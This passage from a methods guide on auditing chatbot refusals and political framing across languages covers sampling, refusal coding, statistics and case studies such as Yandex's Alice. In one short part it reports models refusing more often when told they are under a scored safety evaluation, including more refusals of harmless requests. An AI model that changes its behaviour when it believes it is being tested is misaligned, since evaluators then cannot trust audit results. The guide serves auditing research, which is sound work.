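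The method is easy to apply to political requests, such as "Write a leaflet criticising the king of Thailand". An auditor could translate only "Write a leaflet criticising" into Thai, then only "the king of Thailand". If the second version raises refusals almost as much as translating the whole sentence, the model is probably reacting to the king's title. Thai has a special vocabulary for royalty, so the translated title expresses a reverence that "king" lacks. The auditor could then try a plainer Thai term. This step is essential because Zhou and colleagues did not compare alternative translations of the same words, and translating only part of the request can't separate the effect of a language from that of one translator's choices.

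### App, programming interface or downloaded weights

Most researchers send questions through an API because it is quick and easy to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether API results hold for people who use the website. They sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes, five times each. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed with each other 2.1 points more often.

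The researchers used new accounts with the same settings, opened a fresh browser for every question and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. They turned off web search for ChatGPT and Claude, and asked Gemini not to use it because they could not turn it off. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the API requests made the API answers about as consistent as those from the websites, but barely changed the accuracy gap between the two. The companies don't reveal exactly which models their websites use, so part of the gap may arise because the website and the API run different models under the same name.

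These tests were in English and mostly unrelated to politics. A 3.4-point gap would cancel out in a comparison between languages if it were the same in each one, but it would distort the comparison if, say, the website's filters were stricter in Arabic. The only way to find out is to repeat part of the audit on the website in each language.

Downloaded weights give auditors the most control, because they can keep the file, fix every setting and repeat the test years later. Companies often update their services without notice, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. But downloaded weights come without the company's system prompt, web search or moderation classifier. If a model answers a question on the auditor's own computer but the official app refuses it, and both use the same version, the cause is probably something in the service around the weights.

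Products from the same company can also differ. In a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

Auditors should record whether the model searched the web for each reply. In the American election audit, search was available in both languages, but on the misleading questions about one in six Spanish replies had no linked source, compared with roughly 3% of English ones. On the ordinary questions, only a third of replies without sources were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish. Some of the apparent weakness in Spanish may therefore come from the software searching less often.

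De la Fuente and colleagues set the location of each query to the state in question and used no conversation history. This keeps the languages comparable, but real users' saved preferences and earlier chats may change the answer. An auditor can add a few accounts with a realistic history in each language and check whether the gap between languages changes.

### Why a length limit affects some languages more

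API users normally set a maximum number of tokens for each reply, and the software stops when the model reaches it, even in the middle of a sentence. Languages that need more tokens for the same content reach the limit sooner. In terms of English text,

usable length = token limit ÷ token premium

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a Bengali reply can hold the equivalent of 641 English tokens under GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has a Bengali premium of 1.56, but only 222 under those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the premium is about 4.5. An answer that takes 600 tokens in English would therefore fit with GPT-4o but stop a little over a third of the way through with Qwen2.5 or Mistral.

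A reply that ends too early can look politically biased. For example, a model might set out a government's case first and then its critics' case. If the English reply contains both but the Bengali reply ends before the critics' case, a judge could score the Bengali reply as more favourable to the government.

When Zhou and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, 10% were cut off, and the share varied by 6.8 points across their language versions. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 0.8% of Gemini's replies and none of DeepSeek's. Setting the same limit for every language, as Amayuelas and colleagues did at 1,000 tokens, does not give each language equal space. The auditor should raise the limit until almost no reply reaches it, and report how many still do in each language.

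### How many questions, and how many repetitions

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026), Greene and Shapiro argued that earlier audits had exaggerated how often chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives, mainly because the audits were too small. One of the more alarming figures came from NewsGuard, where Sadeghi (2024) reported that leading chatbots spread a set of Russian disinformation narratives 32% of the time. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro also criticised earlier researchers for not explaining how they composed their questions.

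The researchers used their own software to generate 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from news reports about Ukraine, and put them to five models. They collected nearly 90,000 replies, about three per question for each model. Fewer than 10% of replies agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

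GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Sample size alone doesn't explain the contrast with other audits. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, far too small to account for the gap between 70% and 10%. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream news coverage, so its result describes a weak spot, while Greene and Shapiro's covers a much broader range of questions. This matters when comparing languages, because a subject that is well covered in English may have almost no reliable coverage in Swahili.

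Greene and Shapiro do not name the languages of their 6,000 questions, so their low figure is not evidence that the models behave the same way in different languages. They also mention a separate audit, done with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, in which every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish on questions about voting in the 2026 US election.

How many questions an auditor needs depends on the size of the gap worth detecting. When each question appears in both languages, only those with different outcomes contribute to the gap. As a rough guide,

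questions needed ≈ 8 × D ÷ d²

where d is the gap to detect and D is the share of questions that the model answers in one language but not the other. This gives about an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. If D is 20% and the gap is 10 points, the auditor needs about 160 questions. If D is 10% and the gap is 5 points, the number rises to 320. Each subject or country that the auditor wants to report separately needs its own set of this size.

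In a small audit, noise can easily look like a difference between languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue audited four chatbots and found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 for German and French, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Repetition solves a different problem. It shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. For n questions with k replies each,

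variance of the average = Q ÷ n + R ÷ (n × k)

where Q is the variance between questions and R the variance between replies to the same question. Suppose both equal 1 and the auditor can afford 1,000 replies. Asking 20 questions 50 times gives a variance of 0.051, while asking 200 questions five times gives 0.006, so the typical error is about a third as large. Three to five repetitions are usually enough for an average over many questions. An auditor who wants to make a claim about a single question, such as how often a model refuses to discuss one massacre in Turkish, needs many more repetitions of that question, preferably in several wordings.

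## Measuring whether an answer is given

After collecting the replies, an auditor has to decide whether the user received an answer in each case. "I can't help with that" is easy to classify, but replies that only recommend a search engine, or that disappear from the screen after three seconds, are harder. To treat all languages alike, the auditor needs a coding scheme (a list of categories with rules for applying them) before reading any replies.

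### A coding scheme for replies

Suppose the auditor asks a chatbot in Ukrainian who killed the civilians found dead in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, after Russian troops withdrew in 2022. Seven codes cover nearly every reply it might give.

| Code | Example | Answer available? |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Names those responsible | Yes |
| Partial answer | Gives the number of dead but not who killed them | Depends on a rule set beforehand |
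| Explicit refusal | "I can't discuss this topic" | No |
| Deflection | Calls war a tragedy and suggests a web search | No |
| Blocked or overwritten reply | An error message, or an answer that gives way to an apology | No |
| Wrong language | A correct answer in English | No |
| Off the point | A description of the town's parks | No |

The codes record whether the user got an answer, not whether the answer was true. A reply that falsely blames Ukraine counts as a full answer, and the accuracy score accounts for the falsehood.

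A workable rule is to count a partial answer as an answer if it contains the main fact the user asked for. Researchers who classify politicians' interview replies face the same problem. The instructions in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) separate a half-answer, which addresses part of a question, from a "general" reply, which stays on the topic but offers only platitudes. General replies belong with the deflections. An auditor can also calculate the language gap twice, counting partial answers first as answers and then as non-answers, and report both results if they differ much.

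The last two codes matter most in languages that a model handles badly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes of two open-weight models in ten languages. The models mixed languages in their replies in every language except English and French, and produced nonsense more often in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes added a "not applicable" category during the work for replies that didn't fit the others. Someone who gets nonsense in Telugu has no answer, just as if the model had refused, but the developer needs to improve the model's Telugu rather than its rules on refusing.

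Refusals also vary in form. The Oversight Board found that some were very short and unexplained, while others cited law, company policy or safety. A second label can record how a refusal probably arose. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and sorted the refusals into three types:

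- An error refusal is a moderation error in place of a reply, which the auditor can find in the software's logs.
- A canned refusal is a preset message, recognisable because the same text comes back for different questions.
- A generated refusal is any other refusal, which the model has presumably composed itself.

The first two types suggest a filter around the model, and the third suggests post-training. The distinction isn't perfect, because some generated refusals were statements that the model did not know the person, which may have been true.

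Which language fares worst can depend on how broadly an audit defines a failure to answer. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) covers over 700,000 replies to sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. It separates "hard moderation" (complete refusal) from "soft moderation", which includes evasions, heavy disclaimers, ethical objections and false information. German had the highest rate of hard moderation (13.3%, compared with about 9% for Zulu), but Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation (24.9%, compared with 14.3% for German).

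Much of that soft moderation would not count against answer availability. For example, when someone wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed and gave reasons. The researchers count this as soft moderation because the model didn't go along with the user, but the user still got a substantive reply.

### Keyword rules, human coders and LLM judges

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for a list of phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". It also includes "I don't", so it would wrongly flag an answer beginning "I don't see any evidence of fraud". Because all the phrases are English, an auditor who ran this list over Turkish replies would find almost no refusals and might conclude that Turkish speakers get better service than English speakers.

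Translating the list doesn't solve the problem. Turkish expresses "cannot" inside the verb, as in *cevaplayamam* ("I can't answer") and *paylaşamam* ("I can't share"), so the list would need an entry for every verb a model might use. A translated list may also miss polite refusals. Vij and colleagues report that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which speakers may find rude. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), which also relies on English phrases, suggests collecting a small set of real refusals and extracting their usual openings. An auditor could do this for each language, but the new lists would still miss deflections with no set opening.

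Even in English, phrase lists detect refusals less accurately than a trained classifier. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods with human labels on replies to XSTest, an English test of over-refusal. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and the classifier, WildGuard, agreed on 96.3%.

Looking for the same text in replies to different questions is one mechanical rule that does work in any language, even one the auditor can't read. In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a test of seven chatbots on conspiracy theories, Gemini 1.5 Flash replied to 36 questions with one of three nearly identical stock answers.

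Native speakers can recognise an indirect refusal, but they don't always agree with one another. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 replies, each labels ten as refusals, and they agree on 90. Only five of those 90 are replies that both called refusals. By chance alone the coders would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. Vij and colleagues also found that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again, and most languages in the test had few annotators.

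LLM judges can handle large audits and varied wording, but their accuracy depends on the language. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used one to label replies in English and five Indian languages. For each Indian language, a native speaker reviewed 320 labels. Agreement between the judge and the reviewer (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels. Four prompts accounted for 46 of those, so the problem may lie with a few requests rather than with Telugu in general. All the kappa values may be too high because the reviewers could see the judge's label before giving their own.

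Two refusal detectors can also give very different results for the same languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two on replies in ten African languages. In most of the languages, the baseline found few refusals of unsafe prompts, while the researchers' own detector found more. They suggest this may be because their detector could process longer texts without cutting them off. Yoruba needs many more tokens than English for the same text, so a Yoruba reply may exceed the length limit of a detector that works well in English.

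Judges agree more about open refusals than about evasions. When Lipphardt and colleagues had three models label complete refusals, the average rates ranged only from 7.1% to 9.8%. For soft moderation, two general-purpose models gave rates of 15.7% and 16.7%, while the researchers' specially trained classifier gave 53.9%. Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications and judged the trained classifier right in 91% of cases overall. But it could still be much less accurate in Zulu, and its training data included large English collections.

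Specially trained classifiers can also fail on simple evasions. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier for politicians' interviews that missed 12 clear non-replies. One was just "Whose role?", which the classifier probably missed because it was so short. In another, the politician refused to go into the matter but then made remarks about blame that resembled an answer. Chatbots often surround their refusals with text that resembles an answer too.

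*Think Before Refusal* warns that an LLM judge may refuse to label a sensitive reply. The auditor should pass those replies to a person rather than drop them.

A sensible procedure uses the software's logs and repeated texts to find error messages and canned refusals, and an LLM judge to classify the other replies. Native speakers then label a random sample in every language without seeing the judge's decisions. The sample must include replies that the judge classified as answers, because any refusals it missed are among them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical check on whether a model's labels can replace human ones. An auditor would have to run it separately for each language.

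### Calculating the gap

Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions in English and in another language, L, and a detector labels every reply.

| | Answered in L | Not answered in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in English | 150 | 34 | 184 |
| Not answered in English | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Availability is 184 ÷ 200 = 92% in English and 156 ÷ 200 = 78% in L, so the gap is 14 percentage points. The 150 questions answered in both languages and the ten answered in neither do not contribute to it. It comes entirely from the other 40, of which b = 34 got an answer only in English and c = 6 only in L:

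gap = (b − c) ÷ n = (34 − 6) ÷ 200 = 0.14

The auditor happened to choose these 200 questions, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary:

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √(40 − 3.92) ÷ 200 = 0.030

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the gap is probably between 8 and 20 points.

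McNemar's test asks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If language made no difference, a question that got an answer in only one language would be equally likely to get it in either, and the 40 questions would split roughly 20 to 20. The test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 28² ÷ 40 = 19.6

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 34 to 6. When only a few questions differ, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which treats each differing question as a fair coin toss.

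Estimating uncertainty also takes special care when a rate is near 0% or 100%. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only seven of them in Somali. The low Somali figure is the worrying one because the prompts were harmful. A common method estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the observed results, but if all 100 results are refusals, every sample will contain only refusals and the uncertainty will appear to be zero. For the English figure, *SomaliBench Eval* used a Wilson interval, which avoids this problem and runs from 96% to 100%.

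### Correcting for the detector's errors

So far the example has treated the detector's labels as correct. Two numbers describe how reliable they are, and "refusal" here covers every kind of non-answer:

sensitivity = refusals flagged ÷ all refusals

specificity = answers not flagged ÷ all answers

Suppose native speakers check a sample and find that specificity is 0.98 in both languages, while sensitivity is 0.95 in English and 0.80 in L. The detector therefore misses one refusal in 20 in English and one in five in L. The share of replies it flags consists of the refusals it catches and the answers it flags by mistake:

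flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The detector flagged 16 of 200 replies in English (8%) and 44 of 200 in L (22%), so the corrected refusal rates are

English: (0.08 − 0.02) ÷ 0.93 = 6.5%

L: (0.22 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 25.6%

The gap grows from 14 points to about 19, because the detector was missing more refusals in the language that had more of them. The detector can also show a gap where none exists. If a model refused 20% of questions in both languages, the detector would flag 20.6% in English and 17.6% in L, making English speakers look slightly worse off.

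The accuracy of the correction depends on the hand-labelled sample used to estimate the detector's error rates. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from a sample of 50 refusals in L, of which the detector caught 40. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.67 to 0.89, and for this reason alone the corrected refusal rate could be anywhere from 23% to 31%. To combine all the uncertainty, the auditor can redraw both the 200 questions and the hand-labelled sample thousands of times, recalculate the gap each time, and see how much it varies.

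The formula also assumes that the detector is equally accurate on every type of refusal. If native speakers mostly check flat refusals, but the model mostly deflects political questions, the measured sensitivity will be too high. The hand-labelled sample should therefore come from the audit's own replies.

### Repeated replies, related questions and many languages

An auditor who asks each question five times in each language has 1,000 pairs of replies but only 200 questions, and should calculate one difference per question. If the model answers a question five times out of five in English and twice out of five in L, the difference for that question is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The gap is the average of the 200 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √200. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent could make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should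 be.

Garg and colleagues removed random variation by having the software always choose the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a question that the model would normally refuse 40% of the time appears as either always refused or always answered.

Questions can also be related to one another. If the 200 questions cover 40 events, with five questions on each, a keyword filter that reacts to one event's name may block all five. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

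design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per event and ρ is how strongly the language gaps for questions on the same event are correlated. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 unrelated ones. The interval for the 14-point gap widens from 8–20 points to about 5–23.

Comparing all pairs of languages also produces false alarms. With 13 languages, about four of the 78 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if the model treated all 13 alike. Holm's correction is a common remedy. The auditor ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if language had no effect. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 78, the next below 0.05 ÷ 77, and so on until one fails. That result and all those ranked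 after it are not counted as significant.

Lipphardt and colleagues applied this correction to their 13 languages. Differences in hard moderation remained significant for 61 of the 78 language pairs, and differences in soft moderation for 70. But with hundreds of thousands of replies, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The replies were also not independent, because the researchers reused the same statements across models and locations. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the number of significant pairs.

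### When an auditor can claim parity

Failing to find a difference does not show that a model treats two languages equally. Suppose an auditor asks 40 questions, and two get an answer only in English and one only in L. The gap is 2.5 points, which is far from statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a gap of 9 points, so the audit is too small to determine whether the model treats the languages equally.

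To support a claim of parity, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This begins with a margin, the largest gap that the auditor would still regard as negligible, say 5 points in either direction. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, and claims parity only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (An interval of 90% rather than 95% gives a 5% risk of wrongly claiming parity.)

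| Questions | Answered only in English | Answered only in L | Gap | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −4.6 to 9.6 | No |
| 200 | 7 | 5 | 1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Yes |

The auditor must set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who found an interval reaching 9.6 points could then decide that a 10-point difference is negligible.

The margin should also suit the subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and found very few refusals. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall, with rates of 1.5% in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and zero in English. If its 3,600 replies were evenly divided among the languages, its roughly 16 refusals included six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. A 5-point margin would allow these gaps, even though nearly all the refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The study counted only explicit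 refusals that gave no substantive information, so the rates leave out vague or evasive replies.

A poor refusal detector makes it easier to conclude wrongly that a model answers equally often in every language. If it missed every refusal, measured availability would be 100% in every language. The auditor should therefore run the equivalence test on rates corrected for the detector's errors, using an interval that includes the uncertainty about those errors.

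A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In some prompts, Garg and colleagues told four models that they were in a scored safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two rates roughly level. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 4.5 points in the Indian languages and 1.1 in English. An audit with artificial-sounding questions might therefore find similar refusal rates for harmful requests when the rates differ in ordinary use, or exaggerate a gap in refusals of harmless ones. The effect in an audit is probably smaller than in this experiment, because a normal political question contains nothing nearly as explicit as the announcement.

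### Google's chatbot and questions about Putin

Some of the clearest early evidence of a language gap in refusals came from Bard, the chatbot Google launched in 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Urman and Makhortykh (*The silence of the LLMs*, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They asked about Vladimir Putin and the war in Ukraine and, for comparison, about Russian opposition figures and American and Ukrainian politicians.

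Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Data leaked from the Russian company Yandex indicates that the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines, and Bard's refusals generally matched them. This doesn't show that Google was following the guidelines, because a company worried about errors on sensitive subjects might block many of the same questions. Either way, the effect on a Russian-speaking user would be similar.

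Other chatbots besides Bard had such a gap. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested how well chatbots could verify political information and found that they left significantly more prompts unanswered in Ukrainian and Russian than in English.

Later tests show that Google's restrictions spread beyond Russian. In *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues put 28 questions about Russian disinformation to the chatbots of Google, Microsoft and Perplexity in October 2023 and again in May 2024. They typed each question by hand in English, Ukrainian and Russian, starting a new chat each time, and collected 504 replies. Two people coded the replies, with agreement (kappa) of 0.78 on the variable that included non-responses.

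Between the two rounds, the share of questions that Google's chatbot left unanswered rose from 21% to 29% in Russian and from zero to 21% in Ukrainian. The Russian increase is only two questions, so it could easily be chance, while the Ukrainian increase is six. By May 2024, Gemini also no longer answered in English or Ukrainian whether Putin was responsible for Russia's war crimes in Ukraine. It already left that question unanswered in Russian, so the difference between the languages disappeared.

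The same study shows why wrong-language and garbled replies need their own codes. In 2023, Perplexity failed to answer 86% of the Russian questions, a far higher rate than Google's, because it struggled to write Russian. In May 2024, it answered 82% of them accurately. An auditor who counted every non-response as a refusal would have reported severe censorship that disappeared within seven months.

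Noels and colleagues also tested Gemini with its optional safety filters off and again with the default settings. With the default filters, it refused more in every language, most often on questions about figures from the United States and other developed countries. The two tests used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. But error messages were much more common with the filters on, which suggests that the filters had a considerable effect. By then, Google's caution about political figures was clearly no longer limited to Putin or to Russian.

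### Yandex's Alice and the war in Ukraine

An audit from January 2026 found the opposite pattern of refusals in Alice, Yandex's own chatbot. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes how his project, Policy Genome, asked Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek seven questions about the war in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions all concerned well-known Russian disinformation narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre.

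Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and none in Russian, but 86% of the Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a report for Euronews (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The four Western chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright.

Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice replacing one of its answers. He had asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. He reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that Alice first wrote that Russian forces were responsible, and that a refusal replaced this answer seconds later. This is strong evidence that the refusal came from a check that ran after the model had begun to answer. The coding scheme counts such a reply as overwritten. The auditor should keep both versions, because either one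 alone would be miscoded as a correct answer or an ordinary refusal.

The recording does not show who designed the check or what it was meant to block. Samokhodskyi calls the check deliberate censorship and describes Alice's Russian answers as an "information weapon". Both claims go beyond the aim of his audit. His method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the goal is not to prove intent or infer causality.

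The published percentages are consistent with one reply per question in each language, so 86% means six out of seven. Six questions were refused in English but not in Russian, and none were refused only in Russian. If language made no difference, the probability of all six differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Even with only seven questions, the audit is therefore reasonable evidence that Alice treated them differently in the two languages.

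The audit is much weaker evidence of how often Alice refuses. The Wilson interval is 49% to 97% for six out of seven, and 0% to 35% for none out of seven. These intervals assume that the questions were a random sample, but Samokhodskyi chose them because they matched disinformation narratives, and they all concern the same war. The audit also can't show whether Alice's English answers avoided only the war or political questions in general. Control questions in English on other subjects would help to tell which.

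The result for DeepSeek is weaker. Samokhodskyi reports that it was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). If language made no difference, two such answers would both fall on the same side half the time. Nilsson-Julien reports one further Russian answer with misleading facts, but even three answers would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. DeepSeek may well lean towards the Kremlin in Russian, but showing this would take many more questions.

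Alice's record does not mean that Russian chatbots generally answer in Russian. The Moscow Times (May 2024) reported criticism of Russian chatbots for dodging questions about the war. Noels and colleagues found very high refusal rates in Russian for two models, Yandex's YandexGPT and GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank. They asked for descriptions of political figures and used a different Yandex product from the later audit, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Yandex may also have changed its approach between the two tests. To find out, an auditor would have to put the same questions to both Yandex products on the same day and keep repeating the test.

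## Measuring how an answer is framed

Two answers can contain the same facts and still leave readers with opposite impressions. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and asked for a political analysis, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. Both analyses correctly described when the statement appeared, what kinds of groups signed it and how large Zelensky's share of the vote was. But the Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and described their role as "normative restraint from below".

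The Russian wording resembles the way Russian state media write about Ukrainian campaign groups, and the Ukrainian wording resembles Western political science. But Smirnov held only one conversation in each language, about one document, and no one else checked his reading of the replies. ChatGPT also began each conversation by translating the statement, so a loaded word in that translation could have influenced everything that followed. An auditor has to score the framing of many answers numerically to find out whether such contrasts occur regularly.

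### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a political questionnaire meant for people. The Political Compass, a popular online test, has 62 propositions. The auditor gives the model each proposition and tells it to pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula converts the choices into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left versus right and one for libertarian versus authoritarian views. Repeating the test in another language gives a second pair of scores to compare with the first.

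Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models this way in 14 languages. They used the website's translations of the propositions and varied the instruction around them in 11 ways. In every model, both scores differed significantly between languages. English answers tended to be strongly left-wing and libertarian, whereas Turkish answers from the smaller of two Aya Expanse models were right-wing and authoritarian. The larger Aya Expanse model's scores on the social axis differed significantly for 53 of the 91 language pairs.

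Some of these scores are based on far fewer answers than others. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 29.3 unusable answers in Russian and 0.5 in English. The study's text reports these figures as percentages, but its table labels them as counts, which fits the decimals better. The model's Russian score therefore reflects little more than half of the propositions.

Averaging also puts a model that agrees strongly with both left-wing and right-wing propositions in the centre, alongside a model with mild views. Moreover, people rarely ask a chatbot to tick a box. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that instead uses open-ended prompts, which are closer to real use.

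Questionnaire answers may not predict how the same model judges real proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave eight leading models both Smartvote, a questionnaire for Swiss voters, and 48 proposals from real Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models tended to agree most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, agreement with those parties fell sharply, and five of the eight models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

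### Stance labels

The auditor can also let the model write freely and ask raters to place each answer on a scale. Amayuelas and colleagues used a scale from +2 (the passage clearly supports a position) to −2 (it clearly opposes it), with 0 for neutral, descriptive or balanced passages and a separate option for passages too unclear to judge. They told raters to consider which arguments a passage emphasised and how it concluded, and to ignore its accuracy and whether they agreed with it. The auditor then averages the ratings in each language and subtracts one average from the other.

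The main weakness is that raters in different languages may use the scale differently. A Turkish rater who reads highly partisan newspapers might label a mildly pro-government answer 0, while an English rater gives its exact translation +1. The averages would then differ by a point even though the answers had the same meaning.

Using a different model for each language can also confuse the effect of language with the effect of developer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) includes a comparison of how Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English score political figures. This comparison deliberately combines the two effects, but an audit of language parity has to test the same model in both languages.

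Counting positive and negative words is cheaper than paying raters but harder to defend across languages. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026), a study of how models rate people and AI systems, leaves out its planned word-list results. The lists had never been checked against human coding, the English and Chinese lists were "different instruments", and many of the replies had stopped at the length limit.

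### Blind pairwise comparison

In the pairwise method of Waight and colleagues, a judge picks the more favourable of two replies. This is useful because raters who disagree about how favourable a text is may still agree on which of two texts is more favourable. To make the comparison blind, the auditor removes anything that reveals which language each reply came from and shuffles their order. When nine human annotators compared replies about China blind, they picked the reply to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

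That percentage measures how often one language's replies are more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese replies are always slightly more favourable would score 100%. A model that writes crude propaganda in Chinese on half the questions, and is equally favourable in both languages on the rest, would score about 75%, because comparisons on the rest would split evenly between the languages.

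To look for a slant that both languages share, the auditor can compare replies from several models in the same language and fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into a ranking:

P(A is judged more favourable than B) = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. If a is 3 and b is 1, A should win 75% of the time. The ranking shows which model is most favourable, but not which, if any, is neutral.

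### Grading even-handedness

Anthropic's test of political bias compares replies to paired requests in the same language, such as one to defend the Democrats' health policy and one to defend the Republicans'. If an LLM judge finds three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, the model gets a low score for even-handedness. The judge also records how often replies acknowledge opposing arguments and how often the model refuses.

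Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly above the two Claude models, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Because Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. High agreement between models may mean they are accurate, or that they make the same mistakes.

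The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

An auditor can run this test separately in Turkish and English and compare the scores without translating any replies. But a model could pass in every language tested and still frame its ordinary answers differently in each. It might argue either side of a territorial dispute equally well on request, yet favour Turkey in Turkish and Greece in Greek when someone asks what the dispute is about. Helping both sides equally is also a questionable goal when the evidence for one side is much stronger.

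### The neutral point

Amayuelas and colleagues developed a measure for text that is supposed to be neutral. They locate it between the same model's arguments for and against a position:

1. For one model, one language and one topic (a combination they call a cell), they request ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. For climate change, the position is "environmental policies".
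2. Another program, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar content get similar numbers.
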